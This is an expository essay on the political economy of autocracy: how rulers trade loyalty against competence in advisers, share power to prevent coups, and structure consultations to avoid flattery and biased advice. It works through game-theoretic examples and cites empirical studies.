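Let q be the chance that the ruler is vulnerable, θ the adviser's competence, w his wage and π the cost of being punished. He betrays her if the reward is greater than:

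w + [(1 − q)(1 − θ) / (qθ)] × (w + π)

The table shows the formula's results for a ruler who is vulnerable one year in five and pays a wage of 10. An adviser who is punished loses 40, except in the fourth column, where he loses 80. In the last column, enemies are assumed to offer 20 on average, with large offers rarer than small ones.

| How often his signal is right | Chance she is vulnerable when he sees danger | He betrays her for more than | The same, with punishment doubled | Her yearly chance of being overthrown |
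|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 27% | 143 | 250 | 8.0% |
| 80% | 50% | 60 | 100 | 4.8% |
| 90% | 69% | 32 | 50 | 5.6% |
| 100% | 100% | 10 | 10 | 12.1% |

Without an adviser or precautions, the agent would fall one year in five. An adviser who is right 60 per cent of the time misses many real dangers, but he rarely betrays her because he is never sure that she will lose. An adviser who is always right misses no dangers but usually betrays her. She is safest with an adviser whose accuracy is somewhere in between.

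Doubling the punishment does not deter an adviser who always predicts correctly whether the ruler will fall. He lies only when he knows that she will, and a fallen ruler can't punish him. Harsher punishment works best on the least dangerous advisers, those who might misjudge whether she will fall.

The same adviser is less loyal to a ruler who is vulnerable more often. If she is vulnerable two years in five, the adviser who is right 90 per cent of the time will betray her for 18 instead of 32. Egorov and Sonin therefore expect weak rulers in particular to appoint mediocre people.

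She may be able to appoint better advisers safely if she appoints two. In an extension of the model, a traitor wins only if his colleague also betrays her. Suppose each adviser is right 90 per cent of the time, and one of them sees danger. If he thinks a colleague who sees the same danger has an even chance of joining him, his chance of winning by betraying her falls from 69 to 31 per cent. The reward he would need to betray her rises from 32 to about 120.

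The ruler in this model keeps all the formal authority and, as Egorov and Sonin point out, the adviser has only real authority. The result depends on defining competence as skill at judging whether the ruler will survive, which a good engineer or tax collector may not have. In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), one of the two economists called their original work a "toy model" and said that such models are often impractical for precise estimates.

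### Repression and the cost of losing office

How competent an adviser a ruler will risk appointing depends on what would happen to her if she lost power. In the table, an adviser whose signal is right 90 per cent of the time is more likely to betray the ruler than one whose signal is right 80 per cent of the time, but he also gives fewer false alarms. She takes precautions in 21 per cent of years with the more accurate adviser and in 30 per cent with the less accurate one.

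Suppose the ruler loses 10 by taking precautions. If overthrown rulers can retire to their estates, losing office is a loss of 60, and she expects to lose 5.4 a year with the better adviser and 5.9 with the worse one. If her successor would execute her, losing office is a loss of 140, and her expected yearly losses are 9.9 and 9.8, so she chooses the worse adviser by a small margin.

Egorov and Sonin's 2026 paper explains how a ruler can bring this fear on herself. After each struggle for power, the winner decides whether to execute the loser. Execution may leave her without a challenger for a time, but it also gives her a permanent reputation for repression. If someone later overthrows her, the new ruler will probably execute her, because she would do the same to him if she returned. Once she has this reputation, another execution does it no more harm, so she keeps executing her rivals and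 choosing advisers for loyalty. Their poor advice makes a serious mistake more likely.

Rulers can always get stuck executing their rivals, since a ruler who expects to be executed whatever she does gains nothing by showing mercy. Under some conditions, they can also settle into sparing one another. Egorov and Sonin note that 17 of Mexico's 54 leaders in the nineteenth century held the office more than once. Mercy is easier to sustain when execution is a worse fate, because a reputation for mercy is then worth more, and when killing one challenger does little to deter others.

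The evidence that this explains Russia's invasion of Ukraine is mostly anecdotal. Egorov and Sonin cite Vladimir Putin's growing reliance on old personal connections and his promotion of as many as seven former bodyguards to high office. They argue that advisers chosen for loyalty were too incompetent to warn him, not that anyone betrayed him. Competent advisers who were afraid to speak could have produced the same result. They also cite Timothy Besley and Masayuki Kudamatsu's finding that autocrats' policies tend to get worse late in their tenure, though ageing or isolation could cause that too. Spain under Francisco Franco is a partial exception, since he appointed capable economic reformers after almost two decades in power, but the reforms followed a sharp fall in repression.

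### An adviser who could work for the next ruler

A competent adviser may be disloyal even if he knows nothing about plots, because he can find another job. *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov, 2016) models a subordinate who carries out a task, such as running the economy, and chooses how loyal to be. His loyalty determines the ruler's chance of survival. If the ruler falls, her successor may hire him.

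Suppose that a post at court is worth 50. A gifted treasurer thinks he has an 80 per cent chance of being hired by the next ruler, so he expects to lose only 10 if the current ruler falls. A bad treasurer puts his own chance at 10 per cent, so he expects to lose 45. The bad treasurer therefore has much more reason to defend the current ruler.

Egorov and Sonin's vizier is dangerous because he knows too much about the ruler's prospects, while Zakharov's is dangerous because the ruler's enemies might employ him. Keeping the treasurer away from the garrison reports would reduce only the first danger. A ruler could reduce the second by choosing someone her enemies would never employ, such as a foreigner or a member of a hated minority.

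Zakharov finds that rulers who care more about economic performance hire more competent subordinates and have shorter tenures. Patient rulers hire incompetent ones more often, because they put more weight on staying in power. We should therefore not expect long-serving dictators to have run their economies better than others.

### When the adviser can become the ruler

The viziers in these models help someone else take power or keep their jobs under a new ruler. Scott Gehlbach, Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja are working on a model, "A Relational Theory of Autocracy", in which the adviser can become the ruler himself. He must then decide whether to employ an adviser of his own.

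Ordinary employees can resign if their employer cheats them. Pantoja, Gehlbach and Luo (2025), in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of Autocracy*, point out that a dictator may treat resignation as a betrayal and kill or imprison the man who resigns. His only alternative to staying may then be to attempt a coup, and the threat of one is also what stops the dictator from cheating him.

A competent adviser is more likely to win a coup, and he also has more to gain from it. An abstract in the American Economic Association's *Models of Autocracy* (2026) attributes this larger gain to competent people being better at preventing coups once they rule. For example, a throne worth 10 a year is worth 100 to someone who expects to keep it for ten years but 50 to someone who expects to lose it after five.

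The loyalty condition can roughly reproduce the model's three main results. The next table uses invented figures for four possible advisers. Each ruler's gain is what the adviser adds to her income minus the bribe that keeps him loyal. A capable ruler halves every adviser's chance of seizing power, and a weak ruler multiplies it by 1.5. The weak ruler's throne is also worth 200 instead of 100.

| Adviser | What he adds | His chance against an ordinary ruler | Ordinary ruler's gain | Capable ruler's gain | Weak, rich ruler's gain |
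|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dull | 20 | 20% | 20 | 20 | −22.5 |
| Middling | 35 | 30% | 22.5 | 35 | −41 |
| Able | 45 | 40% | 20 | 45 | −65 |
| Brilliant | 60 | 60% | 10 | 47.5 | −117.5 |

A weak ruler does best ruling alone. Gehlbach calls this the Idi Amin Principle in *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, after the Ugandan dictator who had no regular right-hand man in eight years of rule and often served as his own minister of defence. Amin knew the danger of a powerful subordinate from experience, since he had commanded his predecessor's army before overthrowing him in 1971.

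An ordinary ruler does best with an adviser of middling competence. Gehlbach names this case after Vyacheslav Molotov, Joseph Stalin's right-hand man, who was competent but no match for Leon Trotsky as a strategist or speaker.

A capable ruler can risk relying on a brilliant adviser. Gehlbach's example is Kemal Atatürk, who for most of his fifteen years in power depended on İsmet İnönü, a gifted diplomat and soldier who later succeeded him as president of Turkey. Such partnerships are rare because the ruler must be very capable and find the right person at the right time.

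These cases illustrate the theory but don't test it. The researchers chose one regime for each result, and historians judge a ruler's competence partly by whether he kept his throne. İnönü also looks like a safer choice now than he may have in the 1920s, when nobody knew that he would wait his turn.

### How sharing power buys support and arms its recipients

Paying a general 25 satisfies the loyalty condition only if he believes that the payments will continue. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023), in *Authoritarian Power Sharing*, argue that a ruler who shares money shares power only if she also gives the other side a way to make her worse off for breaking the deal. By this definition, the well-paid government jobs Saudi Arabia gives its citizens are a transfer of spoils rather than shared power, because they don't help citizens stop the ruler from taking the jobs away.

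A separate minister of defence holds shared power. He appoints officers and deals directly with the commanders, so he can threaten a coup if the ruler tries to remove him. This threat makes her promises to him believable, which Meng and colleagues call the commitment effect. But he can also use the same officers against a ruler who has kept every promise, which they call the threat-enhancing effect.

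The general in the earlier example would succeed 40 per cent of the time if he rebelled, and needs to be paid 25 to stay loyal. If the ruler puts him in charge of the capital's barracks so that he can defend his income, his chance of success rises to 50 per cent and the pay he needs rises to 37.5. She gains by sharing power if he would otherwise have doubted her promises and rebelled, but loses if he was already content with his pay, because she now has to pay him half as much again.

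Shared power can help hold an agreement together and, at other times, help the recipient break away. Iraqi governments have at times granted autonomy to the oil-rich Kurdish region, whose militia, the Peshmerga, made the agreement harder for them to break. When wars with the United States weakened the central government after 1991 and 2003, the existing Kurdish government and forces helped the region become independent in practice.

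A calculating ruler will share power only if three conditions hold. The other side must be able to punish her if she refuses, by revolting or by leaving with its wealth, as merchants in medieval Europe could. It must be willing to leave her alone once she has shared. And she must prefer the smaller income she keeps after sharing to being punished.

A ruler may refuse to share power even if sharing would keep her safe for life. Suppose she could have a permanent income of 30 a year by sharing, or 80 a year by ruling alone, with a 10 per cent yearly risk of losing everything. With a discount factor of 0.9, the safe income is worth 300 and the risky one about 421. She would share only if the yearly risk rose above about 19 per cent. A ruler who robs a country until it revolts may therefore have taken that risk deliberately rather than by miscalculation.

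Rulers can sometimes share power without handing out troops. After 1688, the English Parliament controlled military funding and approved it one year at a time, so the Crown had to keep coming back for money. The economist Roger Myerson modelled a ruler who needs her supporters to fight for her but is tempted to cheat them afterwards. If she lets them meet in a court or parliament, they learn when she has cheated one of them and can all desert her. They fight harder because they expect her to reward them. Meng and colleagues warn, however, that supporters who can coordinate to punish a broken promise may also be able to coordinate against a ruler who has kept her promises.

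It also matters whether the power is better for defence or attack. Jack Paine's abstract in the American Economic Association programme reports that strong defensive capabilities on the opposition's side offset some of the damage from the threat-enhancing effect. A governor whose militia holds a walled town far from the capital can protect his revenue but would have trouble marching on the palace. The commander of the palace guard could more easily seize the palace but would have trouble protecting revenue of his own.

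### Loyalty and competence in real appointments

Studies of actual appointments confirm that rulers put loyal people where loyalty matters most. Mai Hassan collected data on about 8,000 appointments of local security officials in Kenya during the 1990s for *The Strategic Shuffle* (2017). The president sent officers from his own ethnic group to areas where the election was close, and kept officers from the opposition's ethnic groups out of those areas.

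Daniel Mattingly studied more than 10,000 appointments in China's army for *How the Party Commands the Gun* (2024). Chinese leaders favoured officers with personal ties to them when they faced threats at home, and put more weight on competence when they faced threats from abroad. Egorov and Sonin's model has only domestic enemies, so it leaves out fear of invasion as a reason for a ruler to accept a dangerous general.

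Loyal appointees can do a worse job. In *The Costs of Patronage* (2018), Guo Xu studied records of British colonial governors from 1854 to 1966. While the minister in London could appoint whom he liked, governors connected to him were more likely to get the better-paid colonies. They also granted more tax exemptions, raised less revenue and invested less than other governors. These gaps disappeared after Britain abolished patronage appointments. The governors had little chance of overthrowing those who appointed them, so the findings show the harm favouritism can do but not whether it makes a ruler safer.

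Other evidence contradicts the idea that a ruler must choose between loyalty and competence. In *Political Selection in China* (2015), Ruixue Jia, Masayuki Kudamatsu and David Seim found that economic growth in a Chinese provincial leader's province helped his chances of promotion more if he had connections to someone at the top. They suggest that personal ties secure an official's loyalty, so top leaders can promote him for his competence without fearing him. In Egorov and Sonin's model, the ruler can't see how attractive the enemy's offer is to her adviser, but a ruler who has worked with an adviser for twenty years may have a fairly good idea.

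Patronage can improve performance. *Patronage for Productivity* (2019), by Hans-Joachim Voth and Guo Xu, compares more than 5,800 British naval officers promoted between 1690 and 1849. On average, officers related to the admirals who promoted them did better in battle than those who were not. Most admirals seem to have used what they knew about their relatives to pick the good ones, although some simply favoured their kin. The Admiralty had less reason than a dictator to fear a talented captain, because he could not seize the throne with one ship.

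A ruler who appoints an old friend may be accepting a less competent adviser, or she may be relying on knowledge of him that she doesn't have of strangers. The models of viziers describe only the first possibility.

### Does sharing power prevent coups?

Rulers are right to worry about the people close to them. Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian rulers who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1945 and 2002, and coups deposed 205 of them (cited in Egorov and Sonin, *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, 2026). Because he counted only rulers who lost power this way, the figure does not mean that two-thirds of all dictators fall to coups. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne's *Global Instances of Coups* (2011) lists 457 coup attempts from 1950 to 2010, of which 227 succeeded. That success rate of about 50 per cent overstates a typical general's chances, because generals with poor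 odds rarely try.

It is hard to tell whether sharing power makes coups more or less likely. Leonardo Arriola, in *Patronage and Political Stability in Africa* (2009), found that African leaders who enlarged their cabinets lowered their risk of losing office to a coup. Most ministries come with money and influence but no troops, so this is evidence about sharing patronage more than military power.

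In *The Enemy Within* (2011), Philip Roessler studied which ethnic groups African rulers admitted to government and found that excluding a group made a coup by it less likely but a civil war more likely. Insiders can use the state's weapons and contacts, whereas outsiders have to raise an army first. Meng and colleagues explain that Roessler regards coups as more dangerous to a ruler than civil wars. That would make exclusion a reasonable choice for the ruler, even though it is terrible for the country.

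Anne Meng was more hopeful in her earlier work on Africa. She argues that some concessions, such as appointing a separate defence minister, stop the ruler from taking all the power, so other members of the elite can count on their future share and have less reason to try to overthrow her. Roessler assumes that they can't rely on the ruler's promises even after she has brought them into government. Paine has suggested that each may be right about different countries. He argues that sharing cabinet posts often failed where large states had existed before colonisation, because a history of wars and slave raiding made promises hard to believe, but usually worked elsewhere.

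None of these comparisons comes from an experiment, and rulers do not share power at random. In Meng's account, leaders who take office weak share power because they have to, while a celebrated founder of the nation can refuse. So coups might be more common among rulers who share power, even if sharing made each of them safer.

A ruler can also divide the armed forces so that no single commander can seize power. In *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), Erica De Bruin used data on security forces in 110 countries over fifty years and found that coups were less likely to succeed where rulers balanced the army with presidential guards, militias or armed police. But setting up a rival force angered the army and could provoke a coup attempt, and failed attempts were more likely to grow into civil wars. In terms of the loyalty condition, the rival force reduced the general's chance of success but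 also made loyalty worth less to him.

Royal succession provides the strongest evidence that a ruler can become safer by giving someone power that could be used against him. A named heir gains followers because everyone expects him to rule next, which puts him in a good position to take the throne early. Yet Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell's *Delivering Stability* (2014), a study of 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800, found that fewer lost their thrones to a challenger where the eldest son inherited than under other rules of succession.

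One argument for making a ruler's son her heir is that he is young enough to wait. Suppose the throne is worth 100 and will fall vacant in five years. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting is worth about 59 to a son who is sure to inherit. If a coup with a 60 per cent chance of success is worth 50 to him, he waits. A brother of the ruler's own age has only an even chance of outliving her, so waiting is worth about 30 to him and he would do better to strike. The son will also strike if he thinks she may disinherit him, so she is safest from him when the law, rather than her favour, makes him the heir.

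## Why powerful people hear flattery, and what several advisers can repair

A ruler with a secure throne and loyal generals can still get bad advice because she is powerful. Her advisers depend on her for pay and promotion, and often she can only judge their work by comparing it with what she already thinks. They therefore have reason to study her opinions instead of the problem she asked them about.

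### Paying advisers who agree

After many decisions, the ruler never learns whether the advice she followed was right. If she raises the dykes and the province stays dry, she can't tell whether the old ones would have held. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, Prendergast (1993) showed how this uncertainty leads employees to conform. An employer who wants her workers to make an effort has to reward good work, but if she judges their work against her own impression, she rewards them for agreeing with her.

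Suppose a flood is as likely as not. The ruler has an impression of her own, which is right 70 per cent of the time, while an adviser who studied the river would be right 90 per cent of the time. She pays him 10 coins if his report matches her impression. As long as he has no idea what she thinks, this works well. His findings match her impression when both are right or both are wrong:

0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66

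A guess would match half the time, so studying the river earns him 1.6 coins on average. Once he has studied it, he does best by reporting what he found.

Now suppose he listens to her at dinner and can tell what she thinks with 80 per cent accuracy. If he repeats it, he earns the 10 coins four times in five. Even if he has found signs of a flood, he will keep them to himself when he believes she expects none, because there is then only a 33 per cent chance that she expects one. He may as well not visit the river, since what he finds there won't change what he tells her.

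His report now only repeats her own view, with some errors. If she believes he is honest and has studied the river, his agreement will raise her confidence from 70 to about 95 per cent, although she is still wrong three times in ten.

Prendergast found that firms may do better without incentive pay, because workers then have no reason to lie, even though they will work less hard. The desire to conform is also likely to make decisions more centralised. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and honesty. In the flood example, the ruler could ask her adviser to estimate the probability that she expects a flood, and pay him by a formula that rewards an honest estimate most.

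| What he found at the river | What he overheard at dinner | Chance that she expects a flood |
|---|---|---|
| Flood | Flood | 89% |
| Flood | No flood | 33% |
| No flood | Flood | 67% |
| No flood | No flood | 11% |

Each combination produces a different answer, so she can infer from his answer what he found. Studying the river also makes his answers more accurate, which raises his pay. But she has to know how well he studies rivers and how well he eavesdrops. Few rulers could measure either skill, and if she is wrong about one, she may misread his answer.

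In Prendergast's model, a boss should hide her opinion until her subordinates have reported. The economist Robin Hanson, in Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men*, objects that real bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions clear. He suggests that they do this to show dominance, or to impress their own bosses, who will think less of a manager whose subordinates disagree with her. Even chief executives have to impress investors and customers. A ruler has fewer people to impress, but she may still want her court to look united to foreign ambassadors.

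Competition for promotion, like pay, can turn employees into yes-men. Nyman and Cummins (2007), in *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, found that this happens when the supervisor starts with a strong opinion and little information arrives later to test it. One of their remedies is to have a committee judge the employees, so that no single supervisor's opinion counts for much.

Some people have an incentive to defy the powerful rather than flatter them. According to Kim and Ryu's *Yes-Men and No-Men*, a person whose knowledge others can't assess may defy an instruction so that they will think he is talented. A ruler who starts to reward dissent should therefore expect some of her advisers to disagree with her for show.

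### One client who matters more than all the others

An adviser may learn to please a powerful decision-maker even if he wants nothing for himself. Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013), in *Pandering to Persuade*, model an adviser who shares the decision-maker's preferences among projects but doesn't care about what she gains by funding none. Suppose she is a ruler who can build a granary or a canal, or keep her money, which is worth 4 to her. Canals have such a bad reputation that even if he recommended one, she would expect it to be worth only 3.5 and would keep the money. This year the canal would be worth 6 and the granary 5. He recommends the granary because she will agree to it, and both end up worse off than they would have been with the canal.

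Hoffman describes a similar pressure on GiveWell, which advised the public as well as Good Ventures. An evaluator with a thousand small donors gains little by studying any one donor's tastes. But if one donor provides most of the money, a recommendation she won't accept is much less useful, so it becomes worthwhile to learn what persuades her. Hoffman believed both sides sincerely wanted to do good, but he thought GiveWell's staff would still have to work very hard to keep the reactions of Cari Tuna, Good Ventures' president, from shaping how they thought.

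Hoffman's argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of trust. People trust a standard service, such as a bank or an online shop, because they would soon notice if it cheated them. For example, a customer who buys a box of eight biscuits can count them. He calls this commodity trust. It works for large numbers of people who don't know the seller, but it is often based on something other than what they most want to know. A testing magazine may rank washing machines by energy use when most buyers care more about how well the machines clean.

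Personal trust means relying on someone's judgement about what would be best for you. This can get you an answer to the right question, but only if the adviser is honest and understands what you want. Hoffman once saw two doctors about an ear problem caused by flying. He wanted to know whether flying again would do permanent damage. Neither doctor had any reason to mislead him, but both assumed that he wanted relief from the pain, and he got his answer only near the end of the second appointment.

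In Hoffman's view, GiveWell had found a compromise. It looked for charities with strong evidence that their work was effective and good value, without claiming to find the best possible use of money, and it published its reasoning so that donors could check it. With one dominant donor, staff would be tempted to weigh any other factors they and she thought relevant, and outsiders could no longer check the result in the same way. Staff would also be tempted to advise her on how much to give. GiveWell had generally avoided doing this with other donors, but it had already made such a recommendation to Good Ventures.

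In a passage that Hoffman quotes, GiveWell gave two reasons for not wanting too much of its support to come from Good Ventures. First, the two had to be able to part if they disagreed strongly enough. If most of GiveWell's budget came from Good Ventures, a split would force GiveWell to shrink, and fear of a split would make it hard to stay independent. Second, raising money from individuals kept GiveWell accountable to them. Without them, its incentives would no longer fit its mission of serving many donors, and it might seem to exist mainly to serve Good Ventures.

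Hoffman thought that limiting Good Ventures' share of donations to GiveWell's recommended charities would not solve the problem, since staff of the two organisations shared an office and worked together on the foundation's other grants. He saw two workable solutions: GiveWell could separate completely from Good Ventures, or it could give up most of its public recommendations and openly become a branch of the foundation. He saw the same problem between GiveWell and the charities it recommended. GiveWell influenced so much of their income that they could feel pressure to change their plans when its staff merely asked a question, perhaps against the judgement of people who knew the work better. His essay gives reasons to expect distorted advice, but not evidence of a particular bad recommendation.

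### Whether power makes people ignore advice

Even honest advice is useless if the power holder ignores it, and experiments suggest that power makes this more likely. *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See et al., 2011) begins with a survey of 208 people who were about to start a business degree, most of whom were still working full-time. The participants rated their own power and confidence, and their co-workers rated how readily they took advice. Participants who reported more power were rated as taking advice less readily.

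This could have happened because self-assured people are more likely to be promoted, so See and colleagues also ran two experiments in which they manipulated participants' sense of power. Power again reduced advice-taking, and the results suggested that this was because it made people more confident in their own judgement. In the last experiment, the participants with more power also gave less accurate final answers.

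An example shows how people lose accuracy in tasks of this kind, where they estimate a fact, such as the height of Niagara Falls, and can revise their answer after seeing someone else's. Suppose the true height is 51 metres, and one person guesses 40 and the other 66. Their average is 53. If the first person gives her own guess four-fifths of the weight, she will settle on about 45, which is further from the true height than the average is.

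Tost, Gino and Larrick (2011) reported four experiments in which people who felt powerful discounted advice from experts as well as novices. In three other studies, Tost and colleagues found that leaders who felt powerful dominated the conversation, so their teams communicated less and performed worse. These effects appeared only when the leader formally held the position. Journals have retracted other papers co-written by Gino over concerns about their data, so the results from See and colleagues are safer to rely on.

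In 2017, the psychologist Frank de Wit and his co-authors reported that people who saw power as a responsibility were more willing to take advice than those who saw it as an opportunity. A ruler who thinks of her office as a duty may therefore benefit more from the same advisers.

Rank also affects whom a group listens to. Nextgov's *The challenge for bosses* (2013) describes an experiment in which one member of a group knew the correct answer to a problem. When the pilot knew it, 94 per cent of the group accepted it, compared with 80 per cent for the navigator and 63 per cent for the gunner. A ruler who asks her court for its collective view may therefore never hear what its most junior member knows.

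Flattery helps people's careers, so a powerful agent can't expect her advisers to give it up. Ithai Stern, who studied its effect on chief executives, told the Kellogg School of Management (2012) that people who ingratiate themselves at work usually get more promotions and higher pay. When asked how organisations could discourage them, he said he wasn't sure anyone could tell people not to do it.

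### Two advisers who want different things

A ruler who distrusts one adviser can ask another. In *A Model of Expertise* (2001), Vijay Krishna and John Morgan studied when this helps. Their decision-maker consults two perfectly informed advisers in turn, and each hears what the other says. She never gains by consulting the second if both are biased in the same direction, but she always gains if they are biased in opposite directions.

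The dyke example shows why. The dykes may need anything up to a million coins, and the adviser always wants to spend 100,000 too much. With his advice alone, the ruler's expected loss was 0.031. Suppose she also consults a treasurer who knows the river as well as the adviser does but always wants to spend 100,000 too little.

In one equilibrium, the river adviser says so when the river needs less than 200,000 coins, and the treasurer says so when it needs more than 800,000. The decision-maker spends 100,000 if the river adviser speaks up, 900,000 if the treasurer does, and 500,000 if neither does. When the river needs exactly 200,000, the river adviser would like 300,000. That is halfway between 100,000 and 500,000, so he likes both equally and has no reason to move his cutoff. The same is true of the treasurer at 800,000, who would like 700,000, halfway between 500,000 and 900,000.

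Her expected loss falls to 0.019. She gains because each man tells her something he would rather not be true, which makes him credible. She would still do better by letting the river adviser decide under a cap, which would reduce her expected loss to 0.0087, though the two advisers may be able to tell her more than they do in this equilibrium. Krishna and Morgan show that one round of advice can never reveal the whole truth, but a longer debate, in which the advisers can rebut each other, sometimes can.

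Two advisers with the same bias can be useful if neither knows what the other has said. Suppose two men with shares in the quarry both know exactly what the river needs. Each hands the ruler a sealed figure, and she spends the lower one. If one writes the true amount, the other gains nothing by writing more, because she will ignore the higher figure. If he writes less, she will spend less than either of them wants. So when one tells the truth, the other can do no better than to tell it too.

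The method would fail if the second man could see the first man's figure, because the first would write 100,000 too much and the second would match him. The method also needs advisers who are almost never mistaken. If each makes honest errors, the lower of their two figures will usually be too low, so both will add something to make up for it.

### Why a second adviser can spoil the first

When advisers are imperfectly informed, adding one can make another start lying. Migrow and colleagues show this with a leader who has some evidence of her own and can consult a loyal but less competent adviser, a better-informed but more biased one, or both.

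In the dyke example, each person sees one sign, which points to either high or low spending. If the river needs 700,000 coins out of a possible million, a good sign points to high spending 70 per cent of the time. Suppose the ruler consults only the expert, whose bias is 110,000 coins. She then relies on two signs, her own and the one he reports, and changing his report from low to high would raise her spending by 250,000 coins. If he sees a low sign, he expects her to spend 110,000 less than he would like if he reports it honestly and 140,000 more than he would like if he lies, so he tells the truth.

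Now she adds a second adviser who is as well informed as the expert. Each report counts for less, so a lie would raise her spending by only 200,000. That would put it just 90,000 above the expert's favourite amount, so he lies. Exaggerating is less risky for an adviser when other people's reports will dilute his own.

The next table applies the model to a loyal adviser who has a bias of 50,000 coins and mistakes one good sign in five for a bad one. The assumptions are that consulting advisers costs almost nothing and that each adviser either reports honestly or tells her nothing useful.

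| Expert's bias | Whom the ruler should consult | Her expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 to 117,000 | Both | 0.039 |
| 117,000 to 125,000 | The expert only | 0.042 |
| Above 125,000 | The loyal adviser only | 0.051 |

If she consulted nobody, she would lose 0.056. As the expert's bias grows, she first drops the loyal adviser, though his own bias hasn't changed, and later replaces the expert with him. With these figures, she consults the expert alone over only a narrow range of biases, because the loyal adviser knows too little to dilute the expert's report much. If he knew nearly as much as the expert, that range would start at about 100,000.

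She may also be able to keep both advisers a little longer. In another version of the model, the loyal adviser sometimes reports a high sign when he has seen a low one, which makes his reports less informative and gives the expert's more weight. As the expert's bias grows, the loyal adviser's reports have to become less informative, until he is no longer worth consulting.

Migrow and colleagues compare these results with appointments made by new leaders. Barack Obama kept George W. Bush's defence secretary, Robert Gates, despite their differences over Iraq. Boris Johnson relied on Dominic Cummings, who shared his commitment to Brexit but had no policy experience. Migrow and colleagues argue that Cummings's presence kept other advisers from speaking honestly. Their main example is Cummings's dismissal of an adviser to the chancellor, which led the chancellor to resign. In the model, though,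 advisers exaggerate because their word counts for less, rather than keeping quiet for fear of dismissal, so the case fits the model's conclusion better than its mechanism.

The model also leaves out reputation. Migrow and colleagues conjecture that if advisers competed to be known for accuracy, adding a second adviser would make the first more honest, because the ruler could check their reports against each other.

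### Speaking in front of others

A ruler can also change what an adviser says by changing who else hears it. Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989) that a speaker may be credible when he addresses two listeners together, even if neither could believe him in private.

Suppose the river adviser wants to sell some land on the bank. In a dangerous year, he gains 5 if the ruler learns the truth, because dykes protect his other fields, but loses 2 if the buyers learn it. He loses only 2 because buyers he had deceived would take him to court after a flood. In a safe year, he loses 2 in quarry orders if the ruler learns the truth, but gains 5 from the higher price if the buyers learn it.

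In private, he will always tell the ruler that the river is dangerous and the buyers that it is safe, so neither learns anything. If he has to make one statement in front of everyone, telling the truth leaves him 3 better off than lying in either kind of year. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline.

GiveWell's public recommendations may work in a similar way. If GiveWell gave a weak charity a good report to please its largest donor, thousands of other donors would read it too, and some would lose trust in GiveWell. Private advice to that donor would not carry this risk.

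An audience can also silence someone who would have been honest in private. Suppose an official would lose 5 by hiding from the ruler that a fort has too few soldiers, but the minister responsible for the fort would punish him with a loss of 6 if he exposed it in front of others. He will tell the ruler in private but keep quiet in council. Public meetings also let advisers hear the ruler's opinion and repeat it.

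A ruler with several advisers may therefore need more than one kind of meeting. She can ask advisers who share a bias to submit their figures under seal, and let advisers who oppose each other rebut one another openly. She should discuss matters that could embarrass someone powerful with each person alone. In every case, she should withhold her own view until they have finished.

### When a better-informed adviser says less

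Finding one very competent adviser may not solve these difficulties, because competent advisers sometimes have more reason to stay silent, as Denisenko, Hafer and Landa (2024) show in *Competence and Advice*. In their model, the adviser has hard evidence, which he can withhold but not falsify. He is more attached to the status quo than the leader is, as career officials often are, and she rewards him for useful evidence.

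Suppose an official wants to change the grain tax by only a quarter as much as the ruler would, whatever the evidence says about next year's harvest. If he shows her the evidence, she makes her full change, which overshoots what he wanted by three-quarters of that change. If he hides it, she leaves the tax alone, which falls short of what he wanted by only a quarter. He will show her the evidence only if the reward for doing so is worth more to him than the unwanted change.

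A more competent official has more reason to worry because the ruler trusts his evidence more and acts on it more boldly. The following figures come from applying the model to this official with a fixed reward. The state of the harvest follows a bell curve, and the official's competence is the share of the ruler's uncertainty that his evidence would remove if he always shared it.

| His competence | How often he shares his evidence | Share of her uncertainty he removes on average |
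|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97% | 8.3% |
| 25% | 84% | 10.7% |
| 50% | 68% | 9.9% |
| 90% | 54% | 8.4% |

The ruler learns about as much from the official who knows almost everything as from the one who knows almost nothing. She does best with an official whose knowledge falls between the two, even though none of these officials threatens her throne as a brilliant vizier could.

With these preferences, the problem arises only because the official wants less than half the change that she does. An official who wanted at least half would always share his evidence, so she should hire the most competent one she could find. She could also offer a larger reward to an official who wants less than half, so that he would speak up more often.

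Ordering an adviser to disclose everything works if he already has the evidence, and it helps most when he is competent. But if he can choose whether to investigate, a competent adviser may avoid learning anything he would have to report. Denisenko and colleagues conclude that in this case the leader should require disclosure only from less competent advisers.

### Collusion and shared sources

Consulting several advisers also fails if they agree on a story. The two quarry shareholders could meet the night before and agree to add 100,000 coins each to their sealed figures. Neither would have to enforce the bargain, because it gives both of them what they want. The ruler would see two matching figures, assume they were independent, and feel sure that she had the truth.

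Advisers with opposite biases have less to agree on. Suppose the river adviser offers to pay the treasurer to help him overstate the river's needs by 50,000 coins. With biases of 100,000 coins in opposite directions, each has a loss of 0.010 if they tell the truth. The lie would cut the river adviser's loss to 0.0025 but raise the treasurer's to 0.0225. The river adviser would therefore pay at most 0.0075, which is less than the 0.0125 the treasurer would need to accept. They might still trade favours across decisions. If the treasurer cares far more about clerks' wages than about dykes, he could stay quiet about the river in return for the river adviser's silence about the clerks.

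Advisers can also mislead the ruler without agreeing to, if they rely on the same source. Suppose the chance of a flood is 50 per cent, and an honest report of rising water is three times as likely if a flood is coming as if one isn't. One such report raises the probability of a flood to 75 per cent, and three independent reports raise it to about 96 per cent. If all three advisers got their news from the same boatman, the probability should stay at 75 per cent, but a ruler who doesn't know this will order an evacuation with far too much confidence.

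Migrow and colleagues also consider a loyal adviser whose evidence sometimes duplicates the leader's own. This duplication affects her choice of advisers in much the same way as lower competence would. A yes-man is an extreme case because his only source is the leader herself.

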